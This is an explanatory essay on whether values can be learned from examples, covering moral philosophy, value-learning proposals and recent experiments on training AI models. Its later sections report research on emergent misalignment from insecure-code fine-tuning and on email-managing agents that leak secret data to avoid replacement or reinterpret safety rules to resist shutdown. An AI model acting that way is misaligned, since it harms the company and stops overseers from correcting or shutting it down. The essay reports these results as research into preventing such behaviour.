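In Dworkin's terms, he has asked the children to follow the concept of fairness rather than his own conception of it. If he had told them to settle hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, he would have laid down a conception, and he would have had to change the instruction if he changed his mind about Bentham. Dworkin stresses that these instructions differ in kind, and adding detail to the first does not turn it into the second.

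He used the distinction to interpret the constitutional ban on "cruel and unusual punishment". The framers lived with the death penalty and evidently didn't think the clause forbade it. If they meant to impose their own conception of cruelty, the clause allows execution. If they were appealing to the concept of cruelty, judges have to decide for themselves whether execution is cruel.

A list of labelled examples doesn't show which of these the teacher intends. Suppose the teacher of the hundred stories believes that reward should always follow effort, so she labels a division unfair whenever someone who was too ill to work receives an equal share. Two of her twenty held-out stories are like this. A learner that has copied her theory will match all twenty of her labels, while one that understands fairness better than she does, and labels those two divisions fair, will match only eighteen.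 If she later changes her mind about illness, she will agree that the second learner was right about all twenty, even though her test ranked it below the first.

Occasional slips are less of a problem than a mistaken theory. If she mislabels story 37 because she is tired, her error probably won't fit any simple pattern, and a learner that prefers simple patterns may ignore it. But her mistake about illness follows a simple pattern, so the learner will only learn it more firmly from more of her labels.

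This can happen with other concepts too. A teacher who thinks that whales are fish will label every whale as a fish. But her pupil can later discover that whales have lungs and suckle their young, and biologists have good reasons for classifying animals by such facts. No physical examination can show whether a division of goods is fair, so people compare it with a clear case, look for a relevant difference, and argue about which principle explains both. To correct its teacher about fairness, a learner needs to be able to take part in such arguments.

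In Dworkin's account, a group shares the concept of unfairness partly because its members agree about a great many standard cases, which they use to test disputed ones. Examples may therefore be enough to teach a learner which concept people are arguing about, even if they can't teach it who is right.

### Concepts that people go on arguing about

In some cases the argument may never end. W. B. Gallie, in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), proposed that this is normal for concepts such as *art*, *democracy* and *social justice*. He thought each names a valued achievement with several parts, which people can reasonably rank differently. One person may judge a country's democracy mainly by its elections, and another by how equal its citizens are. Each knows that others disagree, and defends their ranking with arguments the other can recognise as serious.

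Gallie used examples to explain why such people aren't simply using one word for two different things. He argued that they all trace the concept back to an *exemplar*, an original achievement or tradition that they all respect and that each claims to be carrying on. Democrats of different kinds, for instance, might all appeal to the same popular struggles against unequal government. Because they share an exemplar, they are talking about the same thing, but the exemplar doesn't settle which of them is right.

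If Gallie is right, a learner can't settle these disputes by collecting more labels. Suppose three teachers read a story about an inheritance, and two label the inheritance fair. A learner trained on the majority label would learn that it is fair, but the most important thing to learn may be that people disagree, and why. A learner that averaged the labels would at least record the disagreement, but not what each side thinks the other has overlooked.

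People also contest concepts that aren't about values. Astronomers argued about whether Pluto was a planet until the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition in 2006, and some still object. But a scientific body can reasonably choose a definition of "planet" for convenience, while hardly anyone thinks a vote could settle whether inheritance is fair.

### Understanding "cruel" without caring

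A learner might also need to care about cruelty to understand it. *Internalists* hold that judging an act to be wrong is necessarily connected to being motivated not to do it. *Externalists* hold that the motivation comes from something else, such as a wish to be good, which a person could lack.

The usual test case is the *amoralist*, who agrees that what he is doing is cruel and explains why, but feels no reluctance. David Brink argued in 1986 that we can easily imagine such a person, and that internalism is therefore false. R. M. Hare had already suggested, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), that someone may use a moral word as if in inverted commas. When the amoralist says "cruel", perhaps he means only "what other people call cruel".

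Michael Smith defended a moderate internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He allowed that a depressed person may judge that she ought to help and feel no inclination to do so, but held that she is to that extent irrational. He also questioned whether the amoralist's skill with moral words shows that he has moral concepts. Smith compared the amoralist to a man blind from birth who has a machine that lets him feel the colour of things through his skin. The blind man uses colour words as reliably as anyone else, but people disagree about whether he really has the concept *red*. Someone could likewise doubt that an amoralist who uses "cruel" correctly has the concept *cruel*.

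Psychologists have looked for real amoralists among people with psychopathy, who often seem indifferent to the suffering of others. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners to separate acts that would be wrong even without a rule against them, such as hitting someone, from acts that are wrong only because of a rule. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted the acts, although some components of the scores did. This result makes it harder to claim that people who don't care can't tell what is wrong. But the prisoners only sorted acts, so the study can't show whether they meant "wrong" or "what other people call wrong".

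Thick concepts complicate the dispute, because someone can reject the evaluation in "cruel" without being an amoralist. Someone may think "lewd" reflects silly prudishness and still know very well what people call lewd. Väyrynen (2013) holds that the disapproval typically isn't part of what such words mean. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, listeners infer the disapproval because they know that the people who tend to say "lewd" are those who disapprove of sexual explicitness. If so, a learner could understand the word completely without sharing the attitude.

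In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams thought that an observer living among people with an unfamiliar thick concept could learn to anticipate how they would use it without accepting their values. But to see the point of the concept, the observer would have to imagine caring about what they care about. This seems more plausible than saying that only people who condemn cruelty can understand it. A skilled torturer may understand cruelty very well, since he has to know what will humiliate his victim.

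On Williams's view, examples could teach someone to understand *cruel* if they also conveyed what makes cruelty bad for its victims. A child's lessons usually do this. For example, she pulls her brother's hair, he cries, and her father asks how she would feel if somebody did it to her. A bare list of acts labeled "cruel" leaves out the brother's reaction and the father's question.

### Pointing to good people

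Linda Zagzebski's *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017) puts examples at the center of moral theory. She borrows Kripke and Putnam's idea that samples can fix what "gold" applies to, and proposes that good people are similarly people like *that*, where "that" points to an exemplar, someone supremely admirable. We can therefore start without a definition of goodness. We find exemplars through admiration that survives reflection, then study them to find out what makes them good. She defines other moral terms by reference to exemplars. A virtue, for instance, is a trait that we admire in them on reflection.

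One of her exemplars is Leopold Socha, a sewer worker who hid Jews beneath Lvov during the Second World War. Another is Jean Vanier, who founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. In 2020, the year after Vanier died, L'Arche published the findings of an inquiry that he had had manipulative sexual relationships with at least six women.

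Zagzebski's theory can survive a bad sample, as Kripke and Putnam's can. People who had admired Vanier could say they had been wrong about him, but it is less clear how they knew. Zagzebski can answer that their admiration didn't survive reflection on the new facts. But many would say they stopped admiring him *because* he had exploited people, which suggests that they already had some idea of goodness to judge their exemplars by.

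A learner also has to know what to admire in an exemplar. Socha had been a thief, and his experience of hiding stolen goods in the sewers helped him to hide people there. Somebody who learned "good person" from his example would have to see that his courage, unlike his burglaries, is part of what makes him good. Zagzebski relies on admiration to pick out the right traits, so her theory explains how examples can be enough for a learner who already responds to people much as we do, but it is less helpful for one that doesn't.

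### A rule from a single case

Moral rules may be easier to learn than concepts like *good person*. In "Rational Learners and Moral Rules", Shaun Nichols and colleagues (2016) asked why so many moral rules forbid people to *do* something but not to *let* it happen. Children rarely hear this distinction stated explicitly, so some theorists had concluded that it must be innate. Nichols and his colleagues thought children could work it out from examples.

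A school rule about toys on a shelf might forbid pupils only to put toys there, or it might also forbid them to leave a toy there when they find one. The wider rule has more possible violations, so under the size principle, each example that fits both rules favours the narrower one. If the wider rule has twice as many possible violations, and a pupil hears about five that all involve putting a toy on the shelf, those examples favour the narrower rule by 2^5, or 32, to 1. Nichols and his colleagues looked at transcripts of adults talking to young children and found that nearly all the violations the adults mentioned were things somebody had done. The evidence children receive would therefore support the narrower reading.

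In their experiments, however, adults who learned a new rule settled on the narrower reading after a single violation. One case favours that reading by only 2 to 1, by the arithmetic above, so the participants must have expected rules to be narrow before they saw any examples.

Ayars and Nichols (2017) tested whether such an expectation could come from experience. They taught one group three rules that forbade both producing an outcome and allowing it, and another group three rules that forbade only producing it. When both groups then learned a new rule, the first group was more likely to think that it also forbade allowing an outcome. In a second study, learning three rules that forbade allowing an outcome had a stronger effect than learning one. The participants had learned something about rules in general, which they then used to interpret the next example.

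People also have to learn who a rule applies to. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight examples of members of unfamiliar groups breaking a new rule. The adults and older children used the statistical evidence to judge whether the rule applied to one group or to everyone. The five- and six-year-olds tended to apply it to everyone, regardless of the evidence.

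These experiments are good evidence that people can learn the scope of a moral rule from a few cases. But the participants already understood the difference between doing and allowing, and the rules were about simple acts that anybody could recognise. To learn the rule "don't be cruel" in this way, a child would first need to be able to recognise cruelty.

### Moral prototypes and an early network

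Paul Churchland argued in the 1990s that a child learns to recognise cruelty much as she learns to recognise faces. Her brain adjusts its connections until similar situations produce similar patterns of activity. A typical lie and a typical act of kindness each have their own region in the space of these patterns, and she judges a new situation by the region it falls into. On this view, moral knowledge consists mostly of learned prototypes, and rules are rough summaries of them. Two people may disagree about abortion because one sees the fetus as close to a typical person and the other doesn't.

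Churchland's account explains why people can often recognise cruelty but can't define it, so he might say that the shapelessness of cruelty is what we should expect of a learned prototype. His critics could answer that a child in a slave-owning society would also learn prototypes, including one of the "good slave". Churchland thought that societies correct their prototypes through long experience of living together, as scientists correct theirs through experiment. But then people need some way to notice that a prototype has served them badly.

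Andy Clark, who shared much of this picture, thought that Churchland had undervalued moral language. In "Connectionism, Moral Cognition, and Collaborative Problem Solving" (1996), he argued that people use moral rules and reasons to direct one another's attention. If one sister sees a will as a fair reward for years of care and the other sees it as an insult, each can point out features of the case that support her comparison. They may then find an arrangement that neither prototype would have suggested. Clark considered the ability to discuss a case with others part of moral expertise.

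Marcello Guarini's "Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases" (2006) describes a small test of whether a network could learn to classify moral cases without using principles, as Dancy had suggested. The network read short descriptions in which one person killed another or allowed the other to die, together with a motive or a consequence, such as self-defence or saving many innocent people. Guarini trained it on cases he had labelled acceptable or unacceptable, without giving it any rule about killing. It then classified most of a set of new cases as he would have.

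The network was tiny by current standards. Its cases were built from a short list of features, so it never had to pick out the relevant facts from an ordinary story. It also rated every act on a single scale, from unacceptable to acceptable, and had no thick concepts like *cruel*.

Guarini was at least as interested in how people change their verdicts. Someone may approve of letting one person die to save several, disapprove of killing one to save the same number, and then notice that the two cases differ in only one respect. She has to decide whether that difference justifies both verdicts or whether to give one up. Guarini built a second network that could find pairs of cases that differed in one feature and had opposite labels, but it couldn't determine which label to change. He concluded that although a learner may be able to classify many cases without principles, the best explanation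 of how people *reclassify* them is that they use principles about what matters and why.

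## How could a machine find the value that its examples point to?

Guarini's networks learned only from his labelled cases. Several proposals would give a machine more information. It might have a detailed model of the world before it sees any examples, ask its teacher questions, or watch what people do when they aren't teaching. Each works only if the machine's makers are right about something else, such as how the teacher thinks or which concepts the machine will form by itself.

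### The finger and the moon

Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, describes a machine with three parts. The first learns a predictive model of the world from unlabelled observations. The second takes a few labelled examples of good behaviour and uses the model's concepts to look for what they have in common. The third plans actions that lead to whatever the second classifies as good. The hope is that the machine will have formed most of the concepts it needs before it sees the labelled examples, so a few will be enough to pick out the right one.

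Steiner compares this to teaching an ancient Roman. The word *equus* carries only about a dozen bits of information, but it can make a Roman think of horses, which are very complicated. Potassium-40 is physically much simpler, but he would need a long explanation of it. A concept can be complicated and still easy to point to if the listener already has a short code for it. The scheme assumes that the machine will have a short code for *fair*, and that no unwanted concept with an equally short code will fit the stories just as well.

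A reader of *Communicating concepts in value learning*, an earlier online post about learning from a few examples, raised an objection similar to Yudkowsky's about molecular smileys. The reader argued that a machine that has learned from millions of good and bad burritos might make a perfect one with a tiny self-replicating robot inside, and that this burrito would still resemble the good examples more than the bad ones. The post's author replied that a machine with a good model of the world might have learned a feature like *safe to eat*, but thought this more likely if the machine had also seen what happens to people after they eat burritos.

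Steiner's own objection applies even if the machine never builds anything strange. The best explanation of a set of examples is that they are the things these people would give as examples, because this also predicts their mistakes. A machine that adopted this explanation would learn what people would give as examples of a value rather than the value itself.

A rough calculation shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose the teacher mislabels three of her hundred stories because she finds one of the characters charming. A learner with the right concept of fairness has to treat those three labels as random errors. If it expects errors 3 per cent of the time, it gives the full set of labels a probability of 0.97^97 × 0.03^3, or about 1 in 700,000. A learner that models the teacher perfectly, including her weakness for charm, gives them a probability of 1. For the fairness hypothesis to come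 out ahead, it would have to start out about 700,000 times as probable, which is equivalent to having a description about 19 bits shorter. With a thousand stories and thirty such mistakes, the required advantage grows to about 194 bits, so more examples make the problem worse.

The two hypotheses agree about most ordinary stories. They differ when a machine is capable enough to influence its teacher, because under one of them the machine could make a division count as "fair" by charming her.

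Steiner first tried to solve this by treating the examples as moves in a game. If a teacher shows the machine only real strawberries, it should infer that plastic ones don't count, even if a realistic one would fool her. But the machine must then know that the other player is the teacher, not the whole process that produced the examples, including the ways she can be fooled. Telling it this means pointing to the teacher, which raises the same problem again. Steiner eventually gave up the assumption that understanding what people refer to is a separate skill engineers could add to a learner. He decided that the machine would have to start by modelling people. This was also very hard, because he couldn't identify any single part of his detailed models of people as their values.

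### Asking about the nurse

In *active learning*, the machine chooses which cases the teacher labels. It keeps a set of the hypotheses that fit all the answers so far, finds a case where they give different answers, and asks the teacher to label it. If the learner that approved of the nurse's bonus had had both "equal shares" and "shares that match effort" in its set, it would have found that they give different answers about the nurse and asked the teacher before approving anything.

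If each answer rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, the machine needs about log₂|*H*| questions, where |*H*| is the number of hypotheses it starts with. It needs about twenty questions to find the right one among a million, and at most four for the ten simple hypotheses in the earlier example about dividing things.

This advantage disappears if the machine considers too many hypotheses. If it considers all 65,536 ways to sort the sixteen kinds of division, it needs 16 questions, one for every case. Questions can also fail to halve the set. Suppose *H* contains the right hypothesis and, for each of a million possible cases, a variant that differs from it only on that case. Twenty questions would be enough if each one halved the set, but here each answer rules out only one variant. After 999,999 questions, the machine still wouldn't know the answer to the last case, which might be the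 most important one.

A preference for simple hypotheses would make most of these variants unlikely. But moral rules can have real exceptions, and a rule with one real exception looks just like one of the variants. Some learning methods guarantee few mistakes in total over a long series of cases, but they can't guarantee that none of those mistakes will fall on the decision that matters most.

Active learning also assumes that the right concept is in *H*. If it isn't, the answers may rule out every hypothesis, and the machine can at least report that none are left. If they don't, a wrong hypothesis survives, and the machine has no basis for further queries.

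### Why did Alice go to the fast-food place?

People's actions also reveal what they value. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a machine tries to infer a person's *reward function* *R*, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. The machine can do this with Bayes' rule, treating reward functions as hypotheses and the person's behaviour as evidence.

The machine usually assumes that people choose actions that bring them high rewards, apart from some random errors. If it watches somebody at home and infers that she dislikes spinach, it can also predict what she will order in a restaurant. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One that gives every action a reward of zero fits anything a person does, because no action is better than another.

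A machine can also misjudge what a person values if it misunderstands how she sees her situation. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a family bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she thinks all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes that she knows about the unlocked building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

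Suppose a machine watches Alice make three trips in different parts of the city. On the first, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. On the other two, it is in a courtyard and she goes to the fast-food place. Suppose also that, 95 per cent of the time, she goes to whichever place she likes best among those she thinks she can reach. The probability of her three choices is then:

| | Alice knows about the unlocked buildings | Alice doesn't know |
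|---|---|---|
| She prefers the bakery | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 |
| She prefers fast food | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |

A machine that considers only the first column favours fast food by 19 to 1. If it considers all four possibilities and gives them equal priors, it assigns a probability of about 90 per cent to Alice preferring the bakery. It has to infer her values and her beliefs about the city together, because what it can learn about one from her behaviour depends on the other.

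Rane and colleagues tested this with simulated people in small mazes, where some of the blocks had gaps that a person might not notice. When the simulated person overlooked the gaps and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, the usual method was confident and wrong. The method that inferred both things together was right. They also give an upper limit on how much worse a learner can do if it ignores the person's picture of the world:

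γ · *R*ₘₐₓ · Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward or penalty, Δ measures how far the person's beliefs about the effects of actions differ from reality, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much future rewards count. γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. So a small misunderstanding could do far more harm in long-term plans, though this is only an upper limit on the harm.

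Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. Of these, 70 per cent correctly inferred the person's preference in the difficult case, and at least 98 per cent did in the other three. Their answers correlated more strongly with the joint method's (0.97) than with the usual method's (0.76), but each correlation rests on only four cases. The researchers had also told participants that some people might not notice the gaps, and that everyone goes to the goal they prefer if they think they can reach it. The study therefore shows that people can reason this way when given the right assumptions, but not that they would come up with those assumptions unprompted. The joint method had a similar advantage, since the researchers had built in the one feature that a person might overlook.

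In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that people and machines need to share concepts before anyone can align their values. One of their examples is a young child who thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. She and an adult may struggle to agree on a fair way to share the juice. If a machine saw her fill both glasses to the same height, it might conclude that she wanted whoever got the wide glass to have more, when she was trying to be fair.

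### When the person is trying to teach

Alice didn't know that anyone was learning from her. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a person and a machine play a game. Both get the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. She therefore has a reason to act in ways that teach the machine, even if they aren't the quickest way to get what she wants. The machine should then learn more from what she does. Steiner's difficulty remains, because someone has to specify which part of the world is the person.

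A more recent method separates what a value means from how much each person cares about it. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first have a machine learn what each value means from experts' comparisons, then have it infer from people's choices how much weight they give each value. In one example, a route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though it is less efficient. But any driver who gives efficiency less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability would also take the motorway, so the machine can infer only a range of possible weights from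 one choice.

The method assumes that people broadly agree on what each value means and differ only in how they rank those values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that this isn't always true, since fairness, for example, can mean balanced give and take or an equal share of the work. The method handles disagreements about how much fairness matters, but not those between what Dworkin would call conceptions of fairness. If the experts share a mistaken conception, the machine will learn it and then measure how much everyone else cares about it.

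Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, deal with demonstrations that leave something out. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and pays little attention to the laptop, so her distance from it varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was just thinking about the cup. In their model, the probability of a path τ is:

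P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

Each φ measures one feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop. Each θ is how much the person values that feature, and each β is how much attention she paid to it. If β for the laptop is zero, every value of θ for the laptop fits her demonstrations equally well. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if she had been paying attention to them. It tells her which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. It then gives more weight to what the new demonstrations show about that feature.

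Merker and colleagues tried this with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, its score rose by 0.021 on average, on a scale set by the difference between the best and worst paths available. Its score fell by 0.018 when people gave extra demonstrations without this help, and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot make its mistake. The gain is small, and the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature. They also told participants in advance that all four features mattered.

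The robot can ask only about features on its list. A machine that is learning fairness from a manager's decisions could notice that she treated effort inconsistently and ask her about it, but only if its makers had thought to put effort on the list.

### Running past the coin

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained agents often ran past it to the end. They still avoided the obstacles skilfully but pursued the wrong goal, a failure researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. Getting the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour either goal.

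The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes that a machine should detect when goals that fit the same examples conflict in a new case, and keep both as possibilities. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he describes a benchmark built from pictures of faces. All the smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them, and all the others have the word "sad". A machine rewarded for "happy" pictures could be responding to the faces or to the words. When it meets a sad face with "happy" written on it, it should produce both interpretations rather than silently choose one, so that a person can tell it which to use.

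The machine needs a way to decide which interpretations to keep, and unlabelled data can provide one. Armstrong gives the example of pictures with one digit above another, where two zeros count as "zero" and two ones count as "one". A person sees two features that could sort the pictures, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the left half of the top zero would also be enough, and so would hundreds of other small pieces. If the machine then sees many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it learns that the two digits can differ but the two halves of a digit always go together, so the interpretations worth keeping are the top digit and the bottom digit.

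An agent in CoinRun could satisfy both interpretations by collecting the coin and then running to the end. But two interpretations of a value often can't both be satisfied. If the nurse should get an equal bonus under one interpretation of *fair* and a larger one under another, the machine can't do both, so it has to ask someone or find a reason to choose one.

The order in which a learner meets new cases may also matter. In *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, Armstrong imagines someone who has only ever seen small black dogs. If she next meets wolves and Saint Bernards, she might extend "dog" to include both, and still group dogs with wolves after seeing many other animals. If she had met all the animals at once, she would probably have settled on the usual concept. A machine that extends *fair* one new situation at a time could likewise end up with a concept it wouldn't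 have reached by considering all the situations together.

Armstrong accepts Steiner's point about the finger. If a machine learns from videos of happy people, the videos themselves fit its training data better than human happiness does, so it might fill the world with videos. But he thinks happiness is a fairly simple alternative explanation for a machine that understands the world, and far easier to find than one involving stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If engineers could rule out the videos, the next best explanation might be close to what they meant. He says he hasn't proved this, and thinks we will learn more from experiments than from theory.

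He also gives a hopeful example. The American founders wrote that "all men are created equal", and people later extended this idea to votes for women, which the founders hadn't intended. This looks like a successful extension to us because we already think women should vote, but many people at the time knew the same words and facts and disagreed with it.

### Would any good learner find our concepts?

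All these proposals would work better if capable learners tended to form the same concepts as people. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that they do, and calls this the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. The air in a balloon contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can ignore nearly all the details of those molecules and still predict a lot from the air's temperature and pressure. Wentworth suggests that most physical systems have short summaries like this, that many different kinds of mind will discover them, and that people's everyday concepts are mostly such summaries. If he is right, Steiner's machine would probably form the concept *tree* before anyone labelled a tree.

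LLaMA3-70B organizes its concepts somewhat as humans do, which fits the hypothesis. But the model learned from human writing, so it may have copied our concepts rather than discovered them independently.

*Wittgenstein's Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that a word's meaning depends on the activities people use it in, and that these activities differ between cultures and change over time. GPT-4 wrote the article as an experiment, and the human replies are more useful. Wentworth answered that his hypothesis is about concepts, not words, since one word can stand for different natural concepts in different contexts. Another reader replied that usefulness also affects which concepts people use. A third agreed that concepts depend on purposes, but pointed out that nearly everything that lasts shares some purposes, such as survival. If so, a weaker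 version of the hypothesis could be true, in which different minds share some concepts but not all.

Concepts of value may be among the exceptions. One reader expected the hypothesis to hold for most things but not for morality, because there may be infinitely many valid moralities. Someone else suggested that nature might supply the concepts we use to state moral rules but not determine which rules to adopt. In that case, a machine might find the concept *fair* on its own and still have no reason to prefer one conception of fairness to another.

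Robert Miles argues that even concepts that seem neutral can depend on human values. In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, he criticises a proposal to teach machines only factual concepts, with questions like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" People could then ask a machine what its plans would lead to, and judge the plans by their own values. Miles replies that a very unusual plan might create situations that our concepts don't cover. People would have to extend their concepts, and how they did this would depend on what they cared about, so a machine trained only on factual questions couldn't predict it.

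The concept of death is an example. When ventilators began to keep patients' hearts beating after their brains had stopped working, doctors had to decide whether these patients were dead. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that permanent loss of brain function should count as death. Its reasons included the burden on families and hospitals and the need for transplant organs. Someone who knew everything about how people had used the word "dead" before ventilators, but nothing about what they valued, could hardly have predicted the committee's proposal.

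Miles's argument isn't a proof, and it applies to some concepts more than others. Armstrong points out that a concept in physics often has only one sensible extension when a theory changes. But if Miles is even partly right, engineers can't simply teach a machine all our concepts first and our values afterwards, as *Concept Alignment* seems to recommend. The method Rane and colleagues used for Alice avoids this problem because it infers values and concepts together.

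In *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment* (2024), José Antonio Pérez-Escobar and Deniz Sarikaya draw a more practical lesson from Wittgenstein's discussion of following rules. They ask what leads people to apply rules in the same way, and propose that developers account for those influences when they build training data and write rules for a machine. They also argue that some successful safety techniques already fit this approach. Their approach gives developers a reason to include more of the practice around a value, such as how people use it and correct one another. But this material is also open to interpretation, so developers would still have to test how the machine handles new cases.

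## Do AI models learn a value better when the examples come with reasons?

A list of verdicts leaves out the reasons for them. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. Its answers changed sensibly with many small details. For example, it answered that killing a bear is wrong, but that killing a bear to save your child is okay. People who questioned it online soon found much worse answers, including approval of genocide if it made everybody happy. Jiang's team added warnings against taking its advice and tried to fix the failures. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States, and suggest combining learned judgments with explicit principles.

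Developers now rely more on demonstrations of good behaviour, and some also train their models on explanations of why it is good. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether the explanations help.

### Six thousand flawed programs

A narrow set of examples can teach a model much more than intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Each example answer was a program with a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as one would expect.

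It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained of boredom, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might make him woozy. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were *misaligned*, which roughly means harmful in ways its developers never wanted. The original GPT-4o gave none. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time after similar training.

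In *Emergent Misalignment*, the team's first report from 2025, the researchers also trained models on the same flawed programs but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned. Since the code was the same, the difference must come from the request. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intention the examples seem to show. Someone who hides a flaw in a stranger's program is probably malicious, but writing one for a class is helpful. The stated purpose therefore changed what the models learned from the examples, although nobody had explained any values to them.

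It is still unclear why the harmful lesson spreads so far. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that a model can learn to behave badly in only one subject, but that behaving badly across subjects is a more stable and efficient solution. Even specialists hadn't known about this inductive bias, and experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the result. Good behaviour may spread in a similar way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements well outside the training subjects.

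### Cream cheese and Brie

Many developers write a *model specification*, an account of how their model should behave and why. Anthropic calls its specification for Claude a constitution. Developers usually teach a specification by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations that follow it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between the initial training on ordinary text and fine-tuning. In this stage, which they call *midtraining*, the model trains on computer-generated documents that discuss the specification.

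They showed how it works with an experiment about cheese. In the training conversations, the assistant expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences were consistent with a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. As with the coin that always lay at the end of the level, the training examples didn't determine which goal the model should learn.

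Li and colleagues wrote two specifications that explained the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second agreed more often with pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Models midtrained on the documents but not fine-tuned on the conversations showed the values less strongly.

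Bayes' rule shows how the two stages could work together. Suppose that after the affordability documents, a learner assigns a probability of 10 per cent to "prefer affordable things", 1 per cent to "prefer American things" and 89 per cent to "no general preference". Suppose also that each cheese choice has a probability of 0.95 under either value and 0.5 under no preference. After ten choices, the probabilities are about 90, 9 and 1 per cent. The examples have raised the probability of the affordability preference from 10 to 90 per cent, but it is still ten times as likely as the American preference because the choices fit both equally well.

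This calculation leaves out a fourth hypothesis, that the assistant simply likes those cheeses. That would explain the choices just as well, so the learner also needs a bias towards broader explanations. The experiments with insecure code suggest that language models have this bias.

### Rules, more rules and explanations

Li and colleagues then tried midtraining on a more serious problem. In their test, the model is an *agent*, meaning it can take actions such as sending emails. While managing a company's email, it discovers that the company may replace it and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking secret data. The specification for this experiment included an explanation of why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, along with Buddhist ideas about accepting impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations in which the model had no emails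 to send.

Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models, without midtraining, on demonstrations in which the assistant wrote out its reasoning before answering. These models acted harmfully 48 and 14 per cent of the time, respectively. Both methods therefore gave the models reasons, the first in documents and the second in the demonstrations.

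The advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. On Qwen3-32B, midtraining needed about a tenth as many demonstrations containing written reasoning to reach a given level of safety. But with up to 80,000 demonstrations, both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. Midtraining may mainly reduce the number of examples needed, or this test may be too easy to show any remaining difference.

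In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested what a specification should contain by writing three versions with the same five core rules. One had only the rules, one also explained the values behind each rule, and one divided each rule into many more specific ones. The two longer versions were the same length, and the amount of training was the same for all three. Explaining the values and making the rules more specific both reduced harmful behaviour.

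Explanations had a clearer advantage against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. A model might argue that a rule about preventing harm requires it to avoid being switched off. In Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse appeared in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the extra rules and 2 per cent with the explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. The specifications with extra rules and with explanations were equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference between them.

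### Advice for somebody else's dilemma

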